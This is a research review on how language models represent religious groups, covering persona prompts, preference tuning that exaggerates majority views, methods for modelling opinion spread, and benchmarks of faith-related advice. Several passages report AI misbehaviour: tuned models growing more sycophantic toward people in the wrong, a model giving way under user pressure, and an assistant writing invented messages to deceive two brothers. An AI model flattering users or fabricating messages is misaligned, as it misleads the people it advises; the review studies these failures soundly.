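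The closest work on dilemmas is *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, by Liu, Song and colleagues (2025). They created 500 personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, politics and personality, and had four models judge who was to blame in 131 real disputes between people. Politics and personality made the most difference. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal ones on care and fairness.

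Liu and colleagues note that this matches psychological research, but the models may simply have learned the pattern from textbooks, as Han and colleagues' results on familiar questionnaires suggest. If so, a devout persona might score high on purity for the same reason. The persona also gives up nothing when it decides who is to blame for a quarrel, so its judgments reveal little about sacrifice.

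The indirect evidence makes it plausible that a religious label changes how a persona behaves, but it doesn't establish that the label makes the persona more generous, or by how much. A persona with the label could sound more compassionate yet give the same amount as one without it. A model could also predict a large gap in generosity between believers and atheists but show no gap when it plays them.

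The three possible tests would also differ in what they could show. For the dictator game, an evaluator could compare the model's gifts with the human gifts reported by Hallin and colleagues. For the serial helper, an evaluator could use Dayer and colleagues' results to check whether a model's bias is stronger than people's, but not whether believers really help more. For self-sacrifice, there is no good comparison of believers with atheists. An evaluator could give devout and atheist personas the dilemma in which the participant can divert a train towards himself or herself. If the devout personas chose to die more often, the model would evidently link faith with sacrifice, but nobody could yet say how much it exaggerated a real difference.

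## Tuning a model to match a group's answers

A persona prompt gives the model a group's label, and the model infers the group's views from its training text. A developer who has the group's real survey answers can train the model on them instead. Whether this reduces stereotypes depends largely on which answers go into the training data and what the training rewards.

### Personas, chosen answers and rejected answers

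Zhao and colleagues compared three increasingly strong methods, using Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. Survey questions don't read like chat, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each one as a message someone might send to a chatbot. The model also wrote replies that each argued for one of the answer options, and the researchers discarded any that refused or hedged.

The weakest method is a one-line persona prompt. It includes none of the group's answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a minority view within the group can appear only if the model already associates it with the group's label. Zhao and colleagues used a line telling the model to keep in mind that the user had a certain trait, such as a high income. They didn't tell the model to answer as such a person, so their results for this method may not apply to ordinary persona prompts.

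The second method is fine-tuning on chosen answers. For each question, the researchers found the group's most common answer and collected replies that argued for it. They left out replies that argued for any other answer, even if 45% of the group gave that answer. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the collected replies as probable as possible.

Preference training, the strongest of the three, also uses the other replies. Each training example pairs a chosen reply, which argues for the modal answer, with a rejected reply, which argues for a different one. Direct preference optimisation then minimises

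$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)} - \log\frac{p(r)}{p_0(r)}\right]\right)$$

where *c* is the chosen reply, *r* the rejected one, *p* the model's current probability and *p*₀ its probability before tuning. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays tied to its untuned version. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains on the rejected one, so this method pushes minority views down instead of just leaving them out.

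Zhang and colleagues went further, using reinforcement learning to train models that reasoned step by step before answering. The reward was 1 for the group's most common answer and 0 for any other, even one that 45% of the group gave. After this training, Llama 3 8B gave the most common answer 72.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% after fine-tuning and 53.5% with no tuning.

### Results for 13 American groups

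Zhao and colleagues tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights to match the answers of 13 groups, which they defined by politics, gender, education, income and marital status, but not religion. They trained on 1,065 questions and tested on 265 others. The table covers test questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. The last column shows how often a model tuned to one group gave another group's most common answer.

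| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line persona | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Preference training | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The last column matters because a model could improve just by learning which answers are popular with everyone. Preference training raised the match with the model's own group and slightly lowered the match with others, so the models learned something specific to each group. They were still wrong more often than right. Even across all the test questions, including those on which the groups agreed, preference training raised the match only from about 40% to 47%. Zhang and colleagues' figures are higher partly because their models saw the answer options, so the results aren't comparable.

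The same amount of training helped some groups more than others. Preference training improved the match by about 13 percentage points for Democrats but 7 for Republicans, and by 9 points for women but 3 for men. It also improved more for people who had never married than for married people. Differences by education and income could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues caution that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, because some groups' answers may be less consistent or further from the model's original answers. But a developer who tuned one model to Catholics and another to Hindus couldn't assume that both had improved equally.

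Tuning also changed behaviour unrelated to the survey questions. The researchers measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, using prompts that named no group. In one test, the models replied to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After preference training, the models tuned to Democrats generally affirmed these people more than before, and the models tuned to Republicans affirmed them less. The models tuned to Democrats also abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them, so they hadn't simply become more agreeable. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the change reflects moral opinions the models learned from the survey answers. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between groups may be due to random variation in training.

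### How a 55% majority becomes nearly everyone

Suppose 55% of a group would send £50 to flood survivors abroad and 45% would give it to someone nearby. A developer could train a model on only the majority answer, or on both answers in their real proportions. Before training, the model is equally likely to give either answer. The table shows how often it would say "abroad" if it were trained until it could improve no further.

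| Training data | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer only | 100% | 100% |
| Both answers, 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% |

The top row follows from the data. If "abroad" is the answer in every chosen reply, making "abroad" more likely always reduces the model's loss. Training therefore pushes the probability toward 100%, though in practice it stops before getting there.

The 88% is more surprising, because in that case 45% of the training pairs favour "nearby". With only two answers, preference training settles where

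$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *m* is the share of pairs that favour "abroad". Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the group's odds to the tenth power, so odds of 55 to 45 become about 7.4 to 1. A smaller β exaggerates the majority further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which nothing ties the model to its untuned version and the model always gives the highest-scoring answer.

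The result also depends on how the model answered before tuning. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if a model always gives the same answer before this kind of training, it will still do so afterwards. By the formula above, a model that initially answered "abroad" 1% of the time would do so only 7% of the time after training on the mixed pairs, although most of the group favours that answer. A strong stereotype from pretraining could therefore survive tuning on data that contradict it.

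Training a model on a group's most common answers can also create a stereotype from an accurate survey. If 55% of believers and 45% of atheists would donate to an appeal, a model tuned to the believers' most common answer will move towards always donating, and one tuned to the atheists' will move towards never donating. In the extreme case, the real gap of 10 points becomes 100, and both models score perfectly on matching their group's most common answer.

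Zhao and colleagues' choice of questions adds to this risk. They left out training questions on which all the groups they were comparing had the same most common answer, because a model can't learn from such questions what sets a group apart. If 55% of believers and 52% of atheists would donate, they would drop the question, and the model would not be trained on this evidence that the groups are alike. The researchers claim nothing about the spread of opinion within groups. They wanted to build an assistant that takes one position per conversation, and the most common answer is a reasonable target for that, but a poor one for a model that a charity would use to learn how a hundred different Catholics would respond.

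### Training on the whole spread

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on preference pairs in which the chosen replies followed the real spread of opinion in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa. During training, the models increasingly favoured majority replies, while their scores for minority replies stayed negative and fell further.

Their remedy has two steps. The model first picks a degree of agreement with the proposition, and training matches the frequency of each pick to the country's survey results. The model then writes a reply that fits the pick, and preference training compares replies only for the same pick. Training no longer ranks a reply in favour of giving nearby against one in favour of giving abroad, because each is correct for a different opinion. This brought the models closer to the real spread of opinion. But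 GPT-3.5 had written the replies, and the two models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, had only 0.8 and 2.8 billion weights.

When the task is only to predict survey answers, a developer can train on the percentages directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using 3,229 questions and groups that included religious ones and atheists. Their training minimised

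$$D = \sum_a p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_M(a)}$$

where *p*<sub>H</sub> is the share of the group that gave answer *a* and *p*<sub>M</sub> is the model's probability for it. For a group split 55 to 45, *D* is 0 if the model matches the split, 0.41 if it answers 90 to 10, and 1.39 if it answers 99 to 1. Ignoring a large minority is therefore costly.

On questions that the models hadn't trained on, this tuning reduced the distance from human answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. Llama 3 70B's distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094 on one set of questions. Assigning every option equal probability would give a distance of 0.178. Two random samples of real respondents would differ by about 0.031, so the tuned model was still about three times as far from the group as another sample of its members would be. These figures average over 22 groups, so they don't show how well the method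 worked for atheists or any one religion.

### Sampling values instead of labels

Some methods try to reproduce the spread without changing the weights. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) developed one, called Dynamic Moral Profiling, in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements by other users. From the reasons that people and models gave, they drew up a list of 60 values, such as honesty and compassion. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of all their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs.

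The method starts by estimating how often people mention each value when they discuss a topic, such as family or work. It then uses those frequencies to draw a random profile, usually a few values with a weight for each, and tells the model to judge the dilemma in light of that profile. If 32 people judged a dilemma, the model judges it 32 times, with a different profile each time.

Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who rated the behaviour acceptable with how often the model rated it acceptable. The average gap was 22 percentage points for the best alternative, which pooled the answers of several models, and 8 points with the profiles. They report this as a 64.3% improvement. A fairer test used 300 dilemmas that had played no part in building the list of values, and the improvement there was smaller, with the gap falling from 24 points to 11.

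Most of the benefit came in dilemmas that divided people, where the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The particular values in the profiles seem to matter, because profiles based on moral foundations, which the researchers drew at random in the same way, didn't help at all. More random answers alone would bring a model closer to an evenly split group, but if that explained the improvement, the moral foundations profiles should have helped too. Their failure also suggests that steering a model with a religious group's scores on a few broad foundations may not work.

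Dynamic Moral Profiling matches the users of an English-language forum, and the researchers had no information about those users' religion. To represent Hindus, a developer would need reasons that Hindus have given for their own judgements.

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) took real people's answers to ten World Values Survey questions, turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and combined the sentences into a persona. The model then answered other survey questions as that person, and the researchers averaged its answers over many personas. They tested this in ten places, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and the United Kingdom, with models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. In most cases the predicted averages were more accurate than when the prompt gave only a country or facts such as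 age and education. The improvement was largest in places that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana.

The wording of the sentences affected the results. In one version, the researchers asked for sentences that would lead the model to the right answer without encouraging wider conclusions. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality shouldn't suggest that the person is conservative about everything. Personas written without this precaution were less accurate. A model apparently infers a stereotype from a single fact about someone, and developers can partly prevent this through careful wording.

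The personas' answers still varied less than people's, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. Raising the temperature would vary them more, but it also drags the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model puts 75% of its probability on 4 out of 5 and its average is 3.79. Flattening the distribution until 38% is on 4 might lower the average to 3.37. Abels and colleagues flatten the distribution and then tilt it:

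$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\lambda r_k}$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the original probability of answer *k*, *r*<sub>k</sub> is its position on the scale, *T* is the temperature, and λ is whatever number restores the original average. In the example, the corrected distribution has 44% on 4 and 25% on 5, and its average is 3.79 again. The researchers chose *T* for each question using only the other questions, and the corrected spreads were much closer to the human ones. The correction can't repair a wrong average, so if a model overstates how much believers and atheists differ, the corrected answers will too.

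### Estimating the spread without a survey

Many religious groups have no suitable survey. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to estimate a country's opinions from population statistics alone. Their method always divides the population by age and gender, and also by whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a model rates as relevant to the question. For each resulting group, such as young Muslim women with degrees, a model generates a typical person and then several perspectives that similar people might have. Each perspective yields a set of probabilities for the answers. The method averages these within each group and then across groups.

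The researchers tested it on 2,088 questions in 131 countries, including a subset about health and the environment. Its estimates were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real answers than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. It did better than a method that fine-tuned models on real survey answers in three of four comparisons, but with Mistral 7B the fine-tuned model was clearly more accurate.

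To make sure that errors about different groups weren't cancelling out, Wu and colleagues also checked the groups against individual survey responses. The average distance from a group's real answers was 0.267 with several perspectives per group and 0.381 with only one. This is good evidence that allowing for disagreement within a group helps a model represent it more accurately.

The perspectives are still a model's guesses. A model that associates devoutness with generosity could invent five devout Muslims who disagree about everything except giving. In another step, a model removes implausible combinations of traits, which could eliminate real minorities because they don't fit a stereotype. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Their method also weights every group equally by default, because this gave better results than weighting by population. They found that the models tended to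 be less accurate about larger groups, so equal weights may help by reducing the effect of those errors.

### People who take no position

All these methods rely on data about what members of a group think, but some of what people say expresses no opinion on the subject. Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) studied this in *NepPlural*, a collection of Nepali YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal. Three native speakers labelled 300 comments by their stance on migration, the main reason behind it, the values involved and the emotion. At least two of the three marked 116 of the comments as expressing no stance.

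Three models then labelled the same comments. When they had to choose a stance for every comment, they agreed with one another more than the native speakers did, scoring 0.72 against 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they assigned a stance to all 116 commenters who hadn't expressed one. A developer who checked only whether the models agreed would have missed these errors.

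When the models could answer "no stance", they identified most of these comments correctly, but they also gave that label to 5% to 16% of the comments that did express a view. Human checks of this kind would be useful before anyone tunes a model on text by a religious group. Zhao and colleagues reasonably discarded hedged replies, since these don't show which answer a group prefers, but a model tuned only on firm opinions is trained on no examples from group members who don't have one.

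Without knowing the models' instructions, the native speakers also judged how well three models had written as particular Nepalis. The models got each of the four traits right 59% to 77% of the time, but all four at once only 33% of the time. A model may therefore convey a person's devoutness correctly and still get their other traits wrong.

### Survey answers and behaviour

Tuning a model on survey answers can correct how it represents what a group's members say. If a model portrays atheists as indifferent to suffering, tuning it on their answers should help, because religious and non-religious people report almost the same concern for care. Stereotypes about generosity are harder to correct this way, because the two groups differ more in the generosity they report than in the help researchers observe. Even a model that matched their self-reports perfectly would exaggerate the difference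 in behavior.

Turning survey answers into chat can add another error. In one Reddit post used by Zhao and colleagues, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, then cut his lunch break from 90 minutes to 30 after his supervisor accused him of taking advantage. The reply from a model tuned to Democrats' answers supported him, while the reply from one tuned to Republicans' answers stressed workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans. The researchers point out that this similarity doesn't prove the question caused the replies.

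That question is about what people have done, not what they think is right. Someone may have kept the same hours because they couldn't afford to cut them, but the training data treated "No, I have not" as a position to defend. The same could happen with a question about whether people gave to charity last month. If most atheists in the survey said no, a model tuned to their answers would learn to argue against giving, even if many said no because they were short of money.

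A developer who wants to correct a stereotype about behaviour needs data on behaviour. One option is to tune a model on how much people gave in several economic games, then test it on a game it hasn't seen, both when it is told the recipients' religions and when it isn't. Such data are scarce, and some of the best comparisons of believers and atheists used imaginary money. Abels and colleagues say they haven't tested their personas on behavioural tasks, and Zhao, Suh and Wu and their colleagues measured success by survey answers. It is therefore unknown whether a model that matches what believers and atheists say would also match how they give.

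## How models answer moral questions when religion may matter

A model can match a group's survey answers and still advise its members badly. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she has to forgive her brother, who took money from their mother. The chatbot could assume by default that she is secular and mention boundaries and therapy but never prayer or a priest. If she says she is Catholic, it could make the opposite error and assume she already believes she must forgive him.

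### How often models mention religion

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied the first of these errors, which they call omissive bias. It is a model's systematic failure to mention a perspective relevant to the question. Their AllFaith benchmark, released in May 2026, has 150 everyday questions that don't mention religion, on topics such as grief, marriage, honesty and addiction. One asks whether it is okay for friends to lie to each other.

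The researchers asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each question once, with no information about the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers. The standard was deliberately low, and an answer got full credit for mentioning any religion, religious practice such as prayer, or religious leader such as an imam. The average score was 0.084 out of 1, so only about 8% of answers mentioned religion.

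Whether a response met this low threshold could still be debatable. When a user wrote about having made many mistakes in the past year, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor, and the judge recorded no religious content.

To compare the models with what people expect, the researchers surveyed 1,125 US adults. Each person rated ten questions from a pool of 343 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The ratings averaged about 3, or "maybe". The more religious people were, the higher their ratings, but non-religious people also gave moderate ratings. Across the pool, the correlation between people's ratings and the models' mentions of religion was 0.257, so the models were only slightly more likely to mention religion where people expected it.

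The gap is wider on the final 150 questions than on the whole pool because the researchers kept the questions with the greatest mismatch. Each question had only 32 or 33 ratings, so this selection also favours questions that got high ratings by chance. The benchmark is good evidence that models seldom mention religion on questions like these, but it probably overstates how far they fall short of people's expectations in general.

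It is also unclear where models omit religion most. Wingate and colleagues write in their summary that models mention it less in practical matters such as grief than in abstract questions about meaning, but their results show relatively high scores for grief and low ones for meaning and purpose.

Press accounts differ from the paper in places. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the results covered 14 of the 27 models, whereas the paper reports results for all 27. BYU announced that all major models "ignore" faith, but the researchers write in the paper that they do not interpret the results as evidence of anti-religious bias. They suspect that training and safety policies favour secular, therapeutic advice without anyone having decided to exclude religion. They found almost no mention of religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their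 models should behave.

The researchers belong to the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, whose members are Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish) universities (Deseret News, *Studies find religious bias in AI models*, 2026). These affiliations may have influenced which questions the researchers thought called for religion, though they don't make the counts wrong. Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of the 150 questions.

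### Whether models should mention it more

People's expectations don't necessarily show what a model ought to do. The survey asked about questions that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", so it doesn't show what the participants want from a chatbot either. For the benchmark question "How old is the universe?", people's expectation of religious content was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model provided any. But 13.8 billion years is a complete answer, and most people who ask would gain little from a paragraph on creation stories.

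All the participants also lived in the United States. People in a less religious country might expect fewer references to religion, and people in India might expect references to different religions. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that future surveys should sample more cultures and traditions.

Religious advice that nobody asked for can also feel like proselytising, especially to a grieving atheist. Wingate and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably worry about this. They reply that a model should aim to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user is religious. It could mention clergy or prayer as one possible source of help, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective.

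This is a sensible answer to the worry about proselytising, but the benchmark doesn't measure calibration. A model that ended every reply with "or talk to your pastor" would get a perfect score, whoever the user was. To measure calibration, researchers would also have to include users who don't want religious advice and penalise models for giving it to them.

A model that leaves religion out of its advice may still express religious views when asked directly. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a range of older models a Pew questionnaire that sorts people by how religious they are. Most models came out as somewhat or highly religious, and only one as "Solidly Secular". Most of them were small, and some questions, such as how often they attend services, make little sense for a program. Still, the result suggests that the secular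 tone of models' advice doesn't come simply from a lack of religious text in training.

### Advice about changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), the consortium's companion study, tested whether models treat religions alike when a user does mention them. It used 14 categories, including Catholics, Sunni Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs, atheists and agnostics. In each message, a user who had always belonged to one category said they felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. There were 182 such pairings, counting each direction separately, and 20 models gave 3,640 answers in total.

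GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1, for strongly discouraging the move, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. Six people also scored 28 of the answers and mostly agreed with it. For each category *r*, the researchers then calculated

$$\Delta_r = J_r - L_r$$

where *J* is the average score when the user wants to join and *L* is the average when the user wants to leave. A positive figure means that the models favour the category. A model's overall asymmetry is the average size of this difference, ignoring its sign:

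$$A = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{r} |J_r - L_r|$$

If a model scored 5 for every conversion, it would encourage everyone, but its asymmetry would be 0. If it scored 6 on average for joining the Catholic Church and 3 for leaving, the difference for Catholics would be 3. The researchers do not object to a model that encourages or discourages all conversions, as long as it is consistent.

On average, the 20 models favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. All of them favoured Catholics and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds of encouraging a user to leave the religion were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds of encouraging a user to join were 67% lower. The models agreed much less about most other categories. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured Buddhism while GPT-5.4 disfavoured it, and Grok 4.20 favoured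 atheism although the models disfavoured it on average.

The table shows how much of the variation in scores each factor explained.

| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Religion the user would join | 17.9% |
| Religion the user would leave | 12.3% |
| Which model answered | 14.8% |
| Differences between models in their treatment of religions | 21.1% |
| Unexplained | 34.0% |

The top two rows add up to 30.2%, which is the effect of each religion separately, although Israelsen and colleagues attribute it to "religion pairs". Any effect specific to one pair, such as a move from Sunni to Shia Islam, is part of the unexplained 34%. The 21.1% means that models favour different religions, so a user can't predict from the averages how any one chatbot will respond. The researchers think the differences between models come partly from the training that follows pretraining, but they didn't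 test this.

The models generally supported users who wanted to become atheists, but they were even more supportive of users who wanted to stop being atheists. An atheist who converts usually has no congregation to lose, which could explain some of the difference. The low ranking of atheists therefore may not reflect the old stereotype that they are less moral.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user who was thinking of joining the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. The warning is a claim about the organisation, and its accuracy has to be checked separately from any stereotype about the members' morals. Israelsen and colleagues say that some asymmetries may reflect real differences between religions, such as how open they are to converts, and they don't call the overall pattern bias.

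### When the user states a faith

A direct test for stereotyping in moral advice would keep the dilemma the same and change only the user's religion, from one faith to another. No one seems to have published such a test. The closest study, *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), compared advice to users who stated their faith with advice to users who didn't.

The study used 555 dilemmas based on the texts of eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy. One version of each prompt left out the user's faith. A second included a line saying that the user was a practising member of the tradition and wanted to live by it. A third added a one-page guide to giving good advice in that tradition. After the model's first answer, the user pushed back once, for example by asking it to skip the religion. Two models then scored the advice from −1, if it went against the tradition's texts,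 to +1, if a wise companion from the tradition would endorse it. The table gives the scores after the pushback.

| Model | Faith not stated | Faith stated | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Inkling | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.37 |

One line about the user's faith raised every model's score by at least 0.3. Without it, the models did worst on the Catholic and Sunni Muslim dilemmas, where the religious texts often give a definite ruling. In a sample of failures that the researchers read, models tended to present duties as optional and guilt as something to relieve. In one Eastern Christian dilemma, a user had betrayed a friend and wanted to feel at peace without telling the friend. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted at first, but gave way when the user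 insisted.

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) had already found the same effect for Muslim users. Stating the user's faith raised the scores of seven general-purpose models by 0.34 to 0.60. It raised the score of Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, by only 0.05, because Ansari already assumes that its users are Muslim. The 140 dilemmas in *JaleesBench* are also the Islamic part of *FaithfulBench*, so the two findings aren't independent.

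Both benchmarks show that models change their advice when they know the user's faith, but the benchmarks are less useful for judging whether the advice is right for the user. A model that gave Catholic advice to everyone would do well on the Catholic dilemmas even when the user's faith was not stated, because no non-Catholic user poses them. The low scores in the first column are therefore partly due to models not guessing the user's faith.

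The scoring also treats a tradition's texts as the standard, whatever the user thinks of them. In one dilemma, a practising Catholic had to make medical decisions for a dying father in a place where assisted dying was legal. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave advice in line with Church teaching and scored +1. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it replied that the father's own choice would carry great weight in secular ethics, and its score fell to −1. Kadous and colleagues see this as abandoning a believer under pressure, but the model was also doing what the user had asked.

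A model could therefore score well by making the second error, assuming that every Catholic agrees with the Church. The assumption is fairer here than usual because the added line includes the user's wish to live by the faith, which someone who only mentions being Catholic hasn't expressed.

Religious language also does not guarantee good advice by a tradition's own standards. One *JaleesBench* user wanted to reconcile two brothers by inventing kind words that each had supposedly said about the other. Ansari found a real Islamic teaching that permits some untruths to make peace, told the user that the plan was highly praised, and wrote the false messages. The judges gave this response the lowest score.

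Developers could also train a model to give more religious advice when it hasn't been told the user's faith. Kadous and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which such training raised the share of Gemma 4's AllFaith answers with meaningful religious content from 1% to 30%. This increase doesn't show whether the extra religious content would reach the users who want it, though it would look like progress on omissive bias. The consortium behind AllFaith also paid for part of the work on *FaithfulBench*.

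### Guessing a user's values from a label

Researchers have also varied users' religions when testing other kinds of advice. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models 81 user profiles that combined different religions, ages, genders and ethnicities, then asked them questions about handling emotions, such as anxiety before a presentation. Experts had already ranked the possible responses, and the researchers had removed questions whose best answer might depend on who was asking. In the three models they tested on advice, most of the differences in accuracy were linked to age and gender, not religion. This is mildly reassuring, but questions with one correct answer for everyone leave less room for stereotypes than moral dilemmas do.

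Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 emails from a financial adviser to a client, changing only their religions. When the adviser was Christian, Muslim or Hindu and the prompt didn't give the client's religion, the emails used the adviser's religious language in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, model and financial decision. The models seem to have assumed that the client shared the adviser's faith, or at least wouldn't mind the religious language. But a prompt that asks for an email from a "Muslim financial advisor" is itself likely to produce such language. The researchers studied the wording of the emails, not whether clients of different religions got different recommendations.

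*Alignment by Stereotyping* gives some idea of how strongly a label can influence a model's picture of an individual. The researchers gave seven models profiles of 1,000 real people, with facts such as age, education and occupation but not religion, and asked for each person's survey answers. For 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. The figure was about 50% when the researchers replaced GPT-5.1's answers with those of another group member. When GPT-5.1 saw a conversation with the person instead of the profile, its figure fell from 81% to 32%, although its answers also matched the person's real ones slightly less well.

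If a model has only a person's profile, the group's typical answer is often the best guess, so the 81% isn't necessarily a mistake in a survey forecast. Advice is different because the person can answer questions. The woman with the dishonest brother could tell the model what she believes about forgiveness.

The missing experiment could build on this by giving models her question with no religion mentioned, then with her described as Catholic, Hindu, Muslim or atheist. Researchers could compare what the models recommend separately from how they word it. Adding an irrelevant detail instead of a religion, such as a hobby, would show how much the advice varies for no good reason. In another version, she would state her religion and a view that doesn't fit its stereotype. For example, she might say that she is Catholic but doesn't believe her faith requires her to forgive. If a model still advised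 her to forgive because her faith requires it, it would be relying on her religious label over her stated belief.
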